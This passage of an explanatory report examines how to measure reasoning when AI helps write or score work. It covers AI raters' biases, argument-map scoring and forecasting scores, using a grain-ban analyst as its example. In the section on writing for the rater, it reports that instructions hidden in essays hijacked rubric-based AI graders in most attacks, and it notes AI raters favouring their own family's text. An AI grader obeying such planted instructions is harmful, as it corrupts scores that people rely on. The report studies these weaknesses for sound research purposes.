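| Using counterarguments | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Evaluating the strength of evidence | 0.23 | 0.68 |

The overall figure of 0.61 overstates agreement, since the average across the six subskills is only 0.44. Pooling the subskills probably raised it, because a model can gain agreement just by learning that essays usually score lower on one subskill than on another.

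The model did best on "synthesis", which mostly meant counting citations because 91 per cent of the essays cited one source or none. It did worst on the strength of evidence, the subskill that matters most for the grain analyst. It gave every essay the most common level, which was right 77 per cent of the time but didn't show which essays handled evidence well.

Peczuh and colleagues also describe an essay about exploring Venus that the model scored too high on avoiding fallacies. The model gave too much weight to the number of citations and missed contradictions in the conclusion. The human raters mostly didn't make these mistakes.

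### Planted flaws in fluent reports

Planting flaws in reports tests an AI rater more directly than measuring its agreement with people. In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) chose ten questions that need analysis, such as how a 10 per cent price cut would affect next month's sales. An AI agent wrote two reports on each question from the same sources. One was sound, and the other was just as fluent but contained flaws such as circular arguments, unsupported causal claims and cherry-picked evidence.

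The researchers scored the reports with two automated methods. In RACE, an existing method, a language model writes criteria for the question and scores the report against them. On average, the flawed reports scored about 9 per cent lower than the sound ones, but several scored higher.

The other method, DREAM, was the researchers' own. An AI agent with web search writes challenging questions about the topic and a plan for checking how a report deals with each. It then picks out the relevant reasoning, looks for outside evidence, and, starting from a score of 10, deducts points for gaps, unsupported inferences and neglected counter-evidence. This resembles the approach van Gelder recommended for human raters. The flawed reports scored about 40 per cent lower.

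The comparison isn't entirely fair to RACE, which also gives credit for presentation and coverage. The planted flaws left the presentation intact, so we would expect RACE's scores to fall less. But this doesn't justify scoring some flawed reports above the sound versions. The test used only ten pairs, and a lower score doesn't prove that DREAM found the planted flaws rather than objecting to something else. A stronger test would check whether the agent's stated reasons identified the planted flaws, and how often it penalised sound arguments.

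Ben Avraham and colleagues ran a similar test with 15 facts. They replaced true claims with false ones, such as the claim that people use only 10 per cent of their brains, each supported by a web page. A method that only checked claims against their citations gave almost full marks even when every claim was false. DREAM's score for factual accuracy, which relies on independent searches, fell roughly in line with the share of false claims. An AI or human rater who sees only a report and its sources can't check claims independently in this way.

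### When an AI rates work that an AI helped write

If the analyst drafts her report with a language model and the ministry scores it with one, the rater may favour text that resembles its own. This bias is hard to measure, because a model that favours its own answers may simply write better ones.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, dealt with this by comparing raters instead of texts. Models from four families, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, answered 194 prompts, and a rater from each family judged every pair of answers. The Qwen rater seemed the most biased, but about half of its apparent bias arose because the other raters also preferred Qwen's answers. The researchers therefore measured how much more each rater favored its own family's answers than the other three raters did. The difference averaged 6.7 percentage points and was positive for all four families.

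Familiarity may explain much of this effect. Text from a rater's own model family was about twice as predictable to the rater as other text, and adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61 per cent.

The same raters had a more basic fault, in that 55.4 per cent of their verdicts changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. Choosing at random would have changed about half. These models date from 2024 and newer ones may be more consistent, but anyone using an AI rater can check by running each pair in both orders.

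Other evidence on whether AI raters favour AI text is mixed. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), an AI rater scored an AI's feedback on student work higher than people did, and scored teaching assistants' feedback lower. But in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), human markers gave student essays and AI-written essays almost the same average score (66.2 and 66.4), while AI markers scored the AI-written ones lower. No standard correction will work, so researchers have to measure the bias in each study.

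*Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that AI raters' scores also changed with the name of the supposed author, in directions that varied with the rater and the text. Similarly, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that admissions officers gave markedly lower scores to essays they thought were very likely AI-written, though weaker writing may have prompted some of the suspicion.

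**Shared blind spots.** A more serious problem for the analyst is that the rater may miss the same flaws her AI missed. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a formal logic proof that concluded from two facts that something was "controlled", but left out the rule that connected them. A mechanical proof checker rejected the step, while the AI raters accepted it, apparently because they had filled in the missing rule themselves. An AI rater could easily do the same with the claim that a 12 per cent fall in wheat prices "meets this condition".

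Fluent text makes such gaps harder to notice. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that nearly all AI raters accepted fewer answers when the researchers broke up the flow of the reasoning. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked AI-written answers to a Polish legal exam. Although it was given the correct legal analysis, it scored the answers higher than the examiners did and largely missed the logical weaknesses they had found.

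Awuni and colleagues cite research showing that different models make correlated errors, so a panel of five AI raters provides less independent judgement than its size suggests. None of this directly measures how often a drafting AI and a rating AI miss the same flaw in a person's report, which researchers studying AI help would need to know.

**Writing for the rater.** People can also learn what earns a high score from an AI rater. The crudest way to exploit the rater is to hide an instruction to it in the text. *SoK* (2026), a review of automated grading in law, cites experiments in which such instructions succeeded in 56.9 per cent of attacks on rubric-based AI graders. Honest writers can use a subtler method. If the analyst knows the ministry's rubric, she can ask a chatbot to score her draft, revise it and repeat until the score stops rising. Some revisions will fix real mistakes, but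 others will only add features that raise the score. *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary AI raters judging the logic of reports often responded to superficial features such as wordiness, so this process may make drafts longer.

There is little evidence yet on how far people tailor their writing to an AI rater. In the closest experiment, *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), some writers knew that software would scan their text for signs of AI. Human readers then chose the text that seemed more human, but their choices depended on cues other than whether the writer had used AI. Nobody appears to have followed writers for months while an AI scored their work. A ministry could reduce the risk of such tailoring by keeping the rating prompt private and using a different family of models from the one its analysts use.

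### The case for AI raters

AI raters cost much less than human experts. Peczuh and colleagues spent about $40 scoring 500 essays with GPT-5 and examples, or 8 cents an essay. Yang and colleagues valued their lawyers' time at about $48,500 for some 3,000 judgements, or roughly $16 each. The tasks were very different, but no plausible adjustment would close that gap. With AI raters, a study can afford to rate every draft as well as the final report, many times each.

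Averaging an AI's repeated ratings reduces random error, but not a bias that recurs in every run. An AI rater also doesn't tire, and the researcher can give it the same instructions for every report. It may also be fairer in some respects. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that information about the source of a comment distorted people's judgements of fallacies more than it did AI models' judgements. The people and the models also had trouble with different kinds of fallacy, which is a good reason to use both.

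A sensible way to combine AI and human raters is to have the AI score every report and people score a random sample. Suppose an AI rater scores 400 reports and gives assisted ones an average of 74 and unaided ones 62, a gain of 12 points. Trained people then score 50 of each kind without knowing which is which. On those reports, the AI's scores average 6 points above the people's for assisted work and 1 point above for unaided work. The AI therefore overrates assisted reports by about 5 points more than unaided ones, so the corrected gain is about 7 points.

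If the gap between the AI's score and the people's score has a standard deviation of 10 points across reports, the estimated bonus could be wrong by about 4 points either way, so the sample shouldn't be much smaller than this. The correction only brings the AI's scores into line with the people's, so if the people also reward polish, some of the remaining 7 points will come from polish.

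## Scoring argument maps

One way to stop raters from rewarding polished prose is to have them score an *argument map* instead. This is a diagram of the claims in an argument, with lines showing which claims support or oppose others. The rater sees only the claims and how the writer connects them.

### The parts of a map

Suppose the grain analyst's report contains this argument:

> There is about a 70 per cent chance that the government will lift the ban before the harvest. It lifted both earlier bans once wheat prices had fallen by a quarter. Prices have fallen by 12 per cent since March, so they now meet this condition. The ban is also costing the treasury export duties. A trade official said last week that the ban would stay until next year, but the official was speaking to millers, who profit from cheap grain, and had a reason to reassure them.

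Here is a map of it as an indented list, with square brackets around claims that the text leaves unstated:

- Conclusion: The government will probably lift the ban before the harvest.
  - First reason
    - It lifted both earlier bans once wheat prices had fallen by a quarter.
    - Prices now meet this condition.
      - Reason: Prices have fallen by 12 per cent since March.
    - [The government will treat this ban like the earlier ones.]
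  - Second reason
    - The ban is costing the treasury export duties.
    - [The government wants the duties enough to lift the ban before the harvest.]
  - Objection: A trade official said last week that the ban would stay until next year.
    - Reply: The official was speaking to millers and had a reason to reassure them.

A *reason* is a group of claims, called *co-premises*, that support the claim above them only when taken together. If one co-premise fails, the whole reason gives no support, as Twardy (2004) explains in *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking*. For example, the earlier bans are evidence about this one only if prices have now fallen as far as they had then. The cost to the treasury is a separate reason because it would count even if wheat prices had risen. "Prices now meet this condition" is an *intermediate conclusion* because it supports one claim and is supported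 by another. An *objection* counts against a claim, and a *reply* counts against an objection.

Unstated assumptions are the hardest part to find. Twardy taught students two quick checks devised by a colleague, Neil Thomason. Under the "Rabbit Rule", every important term in the conclusion must appear in each reason, because nobody can reach a conclusion about rabbits without mentioning rabbits. The sentence about export duties doesn't mention lifting the ban or the harvest, so a premise must be missing. Under the "Holding Hands" rule, an important term in one premise must also appear in another premise or in the conclusion.

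These checks test only an argument's wording, so an invalid argument can pass both. Twardy's favourite counterexample is this: a crust of bread is better than nothing, and nothing is better than a juicy steak, so a crust of bread is better than a juicy steak.

### Three ways to score a map

The simplest method is a rubric for structure and relevance. For example, a rubric might give up to two points each for including every claim, grouping co-premises correctly, supplying the unstated assumptions, attaching objections and replies to the right claims, and using only relevant claims. The map above would get all eight points for structure. A hurried rater would probably add two for relevance, because a fall in wheat prices is plainly on topic. The argument would then score 10 out of 10, although the 12 per cent fall is less than half of what the argument needs.

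Another method is to count the claims a person has put where an expert did. *Improving critical thinking using web based argument mapping exercises with automated feedback* (Butchart, Forster and colleagues, 2009) describes software that does this. A student highlights part of a text and labels it, for example as a premise or a co-premise. The program compares the choice with a stored map and shows a tick or a cross.

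The map above would get full marks if it matched an expert's map of the same paragraph. But the expert's map would also include the bad inference about prices, because that inference is in the text. A match shows that someone understood the argument, which is useful in a reading test, but it doesn't show whether the argument is good.

Raters have to assess the strength of each link in an argument map, because a well-structured argument can still be weak. *Beyond Structure* (Backman, Reznitskaya and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a short text against vaccination that other researchers had used to make the same point. The text makes a claim, cites a study, reports what doctors and scientists say and answers them, so it gets top marks for structure. But the study had serious flaws and has since been retracted, and the text answers the doctors by saying that they don't know the writer's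 children.

Backman and colleagues recommend the *Rational Force Model*, which developed from the work of the Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss. Each claim below the conclusion gets two values. *Acceptability* is how good our reasons are for believing the claim. *Relevance* is how much the claim would affect its target if it were true. "All teachers are zombies" has very low acceptability, but it is highly relevant to "School is dangerous for most students". In the numerical version of the model, both values run from 0 to 1, and

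rational force = acceptability × relevance

A claim with an acceptability of 0.8 and a relevance of 0.6 therefore has a force of 0.48. Raters start at the bottom of the map, because the force of the lower claims affects the values of those above. Here are some invented values for the analyst's argument:

| Claim | Target | Acceptability | Relevance | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices have fallen by 12 per cent | Prices meet the condition | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
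| Prices meet the condition | The ban will end | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| The ban is costing export duties | The ban will end | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| The official said the ban would stay | The ban will end (objection) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The reply about the millers gives a reason to discount the official's statement without disputing that it was made, so it lowers the objection's relevance (say, from 0.6 to 0.3). Backman and colleagues leave the detailed rules for combining forces to other work, but supports and objections of equal strength cancel out. Here they nearly cancel out, so the argument gives hardly any reason to expect the ban to end.

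This method catches the mistake that the other two miss, but raters need to know more to use it. To score the vaccination text, Backman and colleagues had to know about the retraction. They accept that the values depend on what the rater knows and warn that raters may not agree on exact numbers.

Reznitskaya and a different team co-wrote a newer study, *Argument chains as a tool to improve automated scoring of argumentative writing* (Flammia, Oyler and colleagues, 2026). They reconstructed the reasoning in 471 essays by American fifth-graders, including the unstated assumptions, and scored each claim for acceptability and relevance. Agreement was encouraging, with a weighted kappa of 0.84 between human raters and 0.81 between human raters and language models. Most of the discrepancies were about the assumptions, which raters have to supply themselves. Agreement on the analyst's work could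 well be lower, because intelligence reports are much more complex than ten-year-olds' essays.

There is also some evidence that people who mark essays as a whole care more about how the parts of an argument connect than about whether those parts are present. In *Argumentation Features and Essay Quality*, Crossley found that the relationships between elements such as claims and evidence predicted human ratings of persuasive essays, while the presence of those elements mostly didn't.

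### Different maps of the same text

Another expert might map the analyst's first reason differently, making the unstated premise a general rule, "The government lifts bans once wheat prices have fallen by a quarter", and placing the two earlier bans under it as evidence. That map would be just as faithful to the paragraph.

The map above has eight claims below the conclusion. Six are in the same place on the second expert's map, but the earlier bans are one level lower and the unstated premise is different. Someone who drew the first map would score 8 out of 8 against that map and 6 out of 8 against the second expert's, for the same understanding of the text. Butchart and colleagues acknowledge that an argument often has more than one correct map, and that students who compare theirs with a model answer may not know which differences matter.

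Scores for link strength can also depend on how a rater draws the map. If one rater treats an inference as a single step with a strength of 0.8, the inference scores 0.8. If a more careful rater splits it into two steps and gives each 0.8, the strengths multiply to 0.64, and the same argument looks weaker.

When raters draw the maps themselves, they can disagree about what the text says as well as about how good it is, even when the text is very short. Twardy's students mapped a two-sentence newspaper letter mocking the idea that Shakespeare was Italian because many of his plays are set in Italy. The letter asked whether Isaac Asimov, whose novels are mostly set in space, was a Martian. The students disagreed widely about the letter, even about what its conclusion was.

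In *The Use of Argument Maps as an Assessment Tool in Higher Education*, Rapanta and Walton (2016) argue that maps can help teachers assess how well students argue. The best-documented test of whether graders agree comes from the University of Pittsburgh, where law students used a program called LARGO to map arguments made before the US Supreme Court. In *Computational Argument as a Diagnostic Tool*, Lynch, Ashley and colleagues (2009) had two senior law teachers grade the maps. The teachers helped to write the criteria and practised on six maps from another case. They sorted the maps by first impression, scored them from 0 to 5 on questions about coverage, correctness and the student's comprehension, and gave each an overall grade out of 12.

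The rank correlations between the teachers' first impressions were 0.71, 0.73 and 0.70 for the three cases, but the teachers disagreed greatly on some maps. One teacher gave a map 1 out of 12 and the other gave it 9.

In *Assessing Argument Diagrams in an Ill-defined Domain*, Pinkwart, Lynch and colleagues analysed teachers' overall grades for 57 maps of one case. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.74. This overstates how closely the original grades agreed, because one teacher was consistently harsher and the researchers had first raised that teacher's grades to remove the difference. They had also converted the grades of a teacher who had mistakenly used a six-point scale. Kappa was 0.83 for maps that both teachers thought very good or very poor, but only 0.10 for the rest.

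Some of that contrast is automatic, since any coefficient of this kind falls when the works are similar in quality. It still matters for studies of AI help because, if AI makes most people's maps fairly good, graders will have to tell apart the kind of maps on which these two hardly agreed.

Some evidence suggests that LARGO maps reflect more than skill with the program. Lynch and colleagues report that, in earlier work, features of students' maps correlated with their scores on a standardised reasoning test and with their years in law school. But Twardy often saw maps so bad that he suspected the students understood the arguments better than their maps showed. Mapping is a skill in itself, so a low score may only mean that someone hasn't had much practice at it.

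### Courses that teach mapping

Most research on argument maps is about teaching. Those studies score students on a separate test, so their results don't depend on whether anyone can grade the maps reliably. The results are evidence that practice with maps may improve reasoning, but they don't show whether a map is a good measure of it.

In the best-known course, which van Gelder developed at the University of Melbourne, students spent 12 weeks mapping arguments on a computer. *Cultivating Expertise in Informal Reasoning* (van Gelder, Bissett and Cumming, 2004) tested the idea that reasoning improves through extensive, deliberate practice. According to Butchart and colleagues, students on the course gained 0.8 to 0.89 standard deviations on the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, and those who practised more tended to gain more (a correlation of 0.31).

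Twardy suspected that much of the gain came from van Gelder's enthusiasm for his own method, so he taught the course himself. His class of about 135 students gained 0.72 standard deviations, even though he thought he had taught the first half badly. Other critical-thinking courses typically produced gains of about 0.3. But he had no control group, and the courses he compared differed in their teachers, materials and students.

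Butchart and colleagues made a closer comparison at Monash University by teaching one course in five ways, each in a different semester. All the students took the California test at the start and end.

| Version of the course | Students | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping with automatic feedback | 43 | 0.45 |
| Peer instruction | 40 | 0.40 |
| Mapping without automatic feedback | 41 | 0.22 |
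| Standard course | 65 | 0.19 |
| Exercises in open-minded thinking | 49 | 0.14 |

In peer instruction, students vote on a question during a lecture, try to persuade their neighbours and vote again. This method did about as well as the best version of mapping, while mapping without automatic feedback did barely better than the standard course. This suggests that feedback and discussion matter more than diagrams. The groups were small, though, and Butchart and colleagues say the differences between them could be due to chance.

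*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) compared 105 Princeton students who took an argument-mapping seminar with 56 who didn't. Both groups answered LSAT logical reasoning questions before and after the seminar. Seminar students improved by 2.6 questions on average and the others by 0.5, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. A grader who didn't know who wrote each essay also scored 15 seminar students' essays 0.87 standard deviations higher than 44 essays from a lecture course.

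The researchers couldn't assign students at random. They recruited the comparison group mainly from students who had been interested in the seminar when it was full, which helps make the groups alike but doesn't guarantee it. The seminar students started with lower scores, and adjusting for this cut their advantage from 2.1 questions to 1.5.

The bigger uncertainty is what caused the gain. Seminar students spent more than five hours a week on problem sets and got individual feedback, and nobody in the comparison group had similar training without diagrams. *An evaluation of argument mapping as a method of enhancing critical thinking* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2012) reports larger gains on the Halpern test among students on an online mapping course, but it too compared the course with no instruction. So there is fairly good evidence that these courses work, but much less that the maps are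 the reason.

### Maps with probabilities

The analyst says there is about a 70 per cent chance that the ban will end. An ordinary map can show that her evidence is weak, but not what the probability should be. Two projects in CREATE, the US intelligence research programme that also funded the SWARM platform, built tools that can calculate a probability. *Co-Arg* (Boicu, Marcu and colleagues, 2018) describes both projects.

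BARD, from Monash University, used *Bayesian networks*. In these diagrams, each claim has a probability that depends on the claims linked to it. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that prices will have fallen by a quarter before the harvest. If they have, she puts the chance that the ban ends at 85 per cent, and if they haven't, at 20 per cent. Then

chance that the ban ends = 0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.395

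Her premises imply about 40 per cent, not 70. She could justify 70 per cent with the same two conditional estimates only if she put the chance of prices falling that far at 77 per cent.

In Co-Arg, which Boicu and colleagues built at George Mason University, users break a hypothesis down into a tree of simpler ones until they can judge each from the evidence. In one example, a usually accurate source reports that a sect has a member with a chemistry degree. The report is "very likely" (80 to 95 per cent) to be true, and a degree makes it "likely" (55 to 70 per cent) that the sect has the expertise to make chemical weapons. Co-Arg takes the lower of the two, so it rates the expertise as "likely". The program also warns users if a hypothesis has only favourable evidence, which may mean they haven't looked for evidence against it.

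Co-Arg's rule of taking the lowest value among the premises is simple, but the resulting score can be too high. If a conclusion needs three independent premises, each with a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 34 per cent, whereas Co-Arg's rule would give 70 per cent.

A rater can use either kind of map to check whether the stated probability follows from the premises, which is hard to do with prose. But a consistent map can still have false premises, and an analyst who wants 70 per cent can adjust the inputs until she gets it. Boicu and colleagues also say that teaching volunteers either system in a couple of hours is a significant challenge. They report no test results for Co-Arg, and the evaluators in CREATE scored its users' written reports, not their maps.

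### Maps that an AI drew

If an AI maps the analyst's finished report, the map may help a rater judge the report, but it doesn't show whether she understands her own argument. The map may also make the argument look better than it is. Mappers are supposed to supply the assumptions an argument needs, so an AI can fill a gap in her reasoning, and the completed map won't show that she missed it.

AI-proposed objections cause a similar problem. A rubric would give the analyst credit for an objection and a reply even if the AI wrote both. An AI rater might also overrate AI-written objections and replies. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that an AI judge gave very high scores to 29 per cent of the worthless critiques written by models, but to only 10 per cent of equally worthless ones written by people. After training, it gave very high scores to none of either kind.

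Researchers could instead use the map to write questions for the analyst to answer without AI. Nobody appears to have tested the following proposals on people whose maps an AI drew.

- Hide an unstated assumption and ask what else has to be true for the reason to work. The Monash software had a simpler version of this, in which students chose the assumption from a list.
- Ask what would follow if a premise were false. If the treasury were not losing duties, the second reason would fail but the first would be unaffected. If the official had never made the statement, the objection would disappear and the reply would no longer matter.
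- Give her a new fact, such as a forecast of a poor harvest, and ask which claims it affects and whether the 70 per cent should rise or fall.
- Ask her for objections before the AI offers any, and count only those as hers.

Raters should agree more easily on most of these answers than on a grade for a whole map, because the structure of the argument largely determines which answers are right. Where two maps are defensible, raters can score a participant's answers against the map she has accepted.

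The questions should be about wheat prices and export duties, and people should answer them without seeing the map. Otherwise someone who has learned the mapping conventions could answer by looking at which boxes are connected, without thinking about the grain trade.

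## Forecasting accuracy as an alternative

Rubrics, pairwise comparisons and argument maps all depend on someone's judgement of the reasoning, which polished prose can influence. A forecast can be scored without that judgement. If the grain analyst gives a 70 per cent chance that the ban will end before the harvest, everyone will know by the harvest whether it did. A fixed formula then turns her probability and the outcome into a score, however well or badly she wrote the report. An AI can't have memorised the answer, because nobody knows it when she makes the forecast.

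Because luck can decide any single outcome, researchers average the scores over many questions.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The most common formula is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

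Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who is certain and right gets 0, one who is certain and wrong gets 1, and one who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25. Some researchers add the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles the score, and others multiply it by 100, so scores from different studies may need converting to the same scale before they can be compared.

The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalises misplaced certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 90 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.81 and a forecast of 99 per cent gets 0.98, which is only a little worse. Their logarithmic scores are 2.3 and 4.6, and a forecast of 100 per cent gets an infinite score, which good forecasts later can't offset.

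Both formulas reward honesty. Suppose the analyst believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*. Her expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²
= (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second part doesn't depend on what she reports, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so she expects to do best by reporting what she believes. Not every formula has this property. If the ministry used the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome, an analyst who believed 70 per cent would get the best expected score by reporting 100 per cent.

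### Calibration and resolution

A Brier score reflects two abilities. *Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. *Resolution* is how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones.

Suppose three people forecast whether each of 100 export bans will end within a year, and 50 of the bans do. The first person gives every ban a 50 per cent chance of ending. The second sorts the bans into two groups of 50 and gives each ban in one group an 80 per cent chance and each ban in the other a 20 per cent chance. In the first group 40 bans end, and in the second 10 do. The third person uses the same groups but gives chances of 95 and 5 per cent.

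| Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 95% or 5% | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.1825 |

The Brier score equals the calibration error minus the resolution plus the uncertainty of the events, which is 0.25 for everyone here. The first person is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts are useless to a minister. The third person knows as much as the second and scores worse only because they are overconfident.

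AI help could improve either ability. When the AI told the analyst that "very likely" was too strong, its comment concerned her calibration, whereas a new fact about the grain trade would mainly improve her resolution. But routinely advising her to use weaker terms might be a mistake. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* examined 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and translated the 2,013 that used terms such as "likely" into numbers. These forecasts were very well calibrated and did well at separating events that happened from those that didn't, but they were underconfident. If the grain analyst's forecasts are like these, an AI that keeps telling her to tone down her language will make her calibration worse.

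### One forecast with AI help

Suppose the analyst gives an event a 60 per cent chance. She then sees that the AI gives it 85 per cent and revises her forecast to 83.

| | Probability | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| AI alone | 85% | 0.0225 | 0.7225 |
| Analyst after seeing the AI's forecast | 83% | 0.0289 | 0.6889 |

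The event happens, and the analyst's score improves from 0.16 to 0.0289. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the AI, because she moved 23 of the 25 points towards its forecast. She would have scored slightly better by copying it exactly. If the event hadn't happened, the same revision would have made her score much worse, though still slightly better than the AI's because she didn't move all the way to its forecast.

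These calculations require a person's first forecast, made before she receives advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment that collects one. Participants play city managers, make a forecast from the information on a card, receive advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert, and submit a final forecast. The size of the revision measures how much they rely on the advice, but not whether they were right to rely on it.

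### What the person adds

The simplest way to isolate the analyst's contribution is to compare her revised forecasts with the AI's own forecasts on the same questions. Even if hers are less accurate, she may know things the AI doesn't and be using them badly.

Researchers can test whether a person's unaided forecasts add information to an AI's by combining the two with a fixed rule, such as an average, and checking whether the combination is more accurate than the AI alone. Developers already test AI forecasters this way. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) was less accurate than the prices on a prediction market, where people bet on events, but combining its forecasts with the prices was more accurate than using the prices alone. Its forecasts therefore contained some information that the prices did not reflect.

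*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared how well language models and people predicted which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website, while the fundraising was still under way. All worked from the same anonymous summaries. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final ranking, and the best person's had a correlation of 0.45. When the researchers merged these two rankings, the correlation was 0.67, so adding the person's ranking made the model's less accurate. Giving the person's ranking less weight might have avoided this. The people never worked with the models, so the result doesn't show how well they could have predicted together.

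A more sensitive check is to compare questions to which the AI gives the same probability. Suppose it gives 85 per cent on 400 questions, and the analyst's own forecast is higher on 200 of them and lower on the other 200. If 180 events happen in the first group but only 160 in the second, her forecasts contain information that the AI's don't.

She may not use that information well. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that AI help can worsen people's decisions if they treat overlapping information as independent. Suppose the analyst starts at 50 per cent and moves to 70 after reading some price data, and the AI also gives 70. If the AI used separate evidence of the same strength, the combined evidence would justify about 84 per cent. If it read the same price data, she should stay at 70. Moving to 84 would then worsen her expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.23, although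 she would probably feel that the AI had confirmed her view.

### How many questions it takes

Luck makes these comparisons slow. Suppose the analyst is truly better than the AI by 0.02 on average, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 from question to question. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting her advantage, researchers need about

7.84 × (0.2 / 0.02)² ≈ 780 questions

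At two questions a week, that would take her more than seven years. The questions also have to be independent. Ten forecasts about wheat prices in neighbouring countries may all fail because of one drought, in which case they provide little more evidence than a single forecast would.

A gap of 0.02 is meaningful because good and ordinary forecasters differ by about that much. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists published results from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI with human forecasters. The general public had an average Brier score of 0.121, and *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments, averaged 0.096. With 50 questions and the same standard deviation of 0.2, a study could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.08 or more, roughly three times the difference between these two groups.

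Recruiting more people solves only part of the problem. If 200 analysts forecast the same ten events, the ministry will learn quite precisely whether AI helped on those events, but not whether it would help on later ones.

### Whether accurate forecasters reason better

Forecasting accuracy can be a good measure of reasoning only if it doesn't depend mostly on luck or inside knowledge. The best evidence that it doesn't comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that entered forecasting tournaments run by IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, from 2010 to 2015. The team randomly assigned thousands of people to work alone or in groups, with or without training. The training taught people to look for similar past cases, average several predictions and avoid overconfidence.

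Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) analysed the forecasters' written explanations in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*. They estimate that training improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations and working in a team by 0.18. These estimates include only people who explained at least ten forecasts in a year. In some groups, this was a small minority, so the groups may no longer have been alike.

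The researchers used software to look for two habits in the explanations. One was using a *comparison class*, a set of similar cases that shows how often something happens. For example, when people forecast whether North Korea would test a missile, one noted when the country had last launched one, while another speculated about its leader's mood. The second habit was *dialectical complexity*, or weighing considerations that support different conclusions.

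Using comparison classes and showing dialectical complexity both correlated with forecasting accuracy. Across 1,948 yearly records, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.28, respectively. In a later tournament with 485 paid forecasters, they were only 0.18 and 0.20. Better forecasters also tended to write longer explanations, but both habits predicted accuracy better than length did.

These correlations are evidence that accuracy reflects how people reason, though even the highest accounts for only about 10 per cent of the variation. They are also better evidence than asking people how they reason. In the project's fourth year, forecasters ticked a box if they had used a comparison class. Their answers correlated only 0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for the software's scores.

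The explanations are easier to improve than the forecasts. The project told some people that it would judge them on how well their explanations followed the training guidelines, not on accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues estimate that this added about 21 words to each explanation but only 0.04 standard deviations to accuracy. AI would probably widen the gap, because the software recognised comparison classes from words such as "year", "average" and "than", which a chatbot can put into an explanation of any forecast.

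### Trials of forecasting with AI

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest trial. In November 2023, 991 people predicted six numbers, including a US share index, the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December, and the computing rate of the Bitcoin network. Because the predictions were numbers and not probabilities, the researchers measured their distance from the correct values instead of using Brier scores.

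Every participant had to consult a chatbot at least once. One group used GPT-4 Turbo instructed to follow good forecasting practice. Another used the same model told to be overconfident and ignore *base rates* (how often similar things happen). The comparison group used an older, weaker model that would not give forecasts. The errors in the table are in standard deviations of the comparison group's errors.

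| Assistant | Average error | Average error without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, good advice | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, deliberately poor advice | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The good assistant reduced errors by 24 per cent and the poor one by 28 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet when the researchers asked both assistants for direct forecasts, the good one was closer on all six questions. For instance, it overestimated the number of migrants by 20 per cent, while the poor one overestimated it by 471 per cent.

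The Bitcoin question explains much of this. Many people gave figures that were far too low, perhaps because they confused the network's computing rate with the price of a bitcoin, and the poor assistant happened to push their answers up. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41 per cent and the poor one by 29. The researchers decided to exclude the question only after seeing the results, so this comparison needs repeating.

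Even then, the poor assistant helped individuals. It may have stopped some people from making wild guesses while pulling everyone towards the same mistakes. The group medians fit this explanation. Without the Bitcoin question, the median forecasts had an average error of 0.15 in the comparison group, 0.11 with the good assistant and 0.28 with the poor one. A ministry that averaged its analysts' forecasts could therefore get a less accurate result with a poor assistant, even if most of the analysts became more accurate individually.

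Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that talking to such assistants may improve people's reasoning about the future. Their trial can't show this, because participants could copy the assistant's numbers, and nobody made forecasts without the assistant afterwards. The trial also had no group without AI, so the results show the benefit of a better assistant over a worse one.

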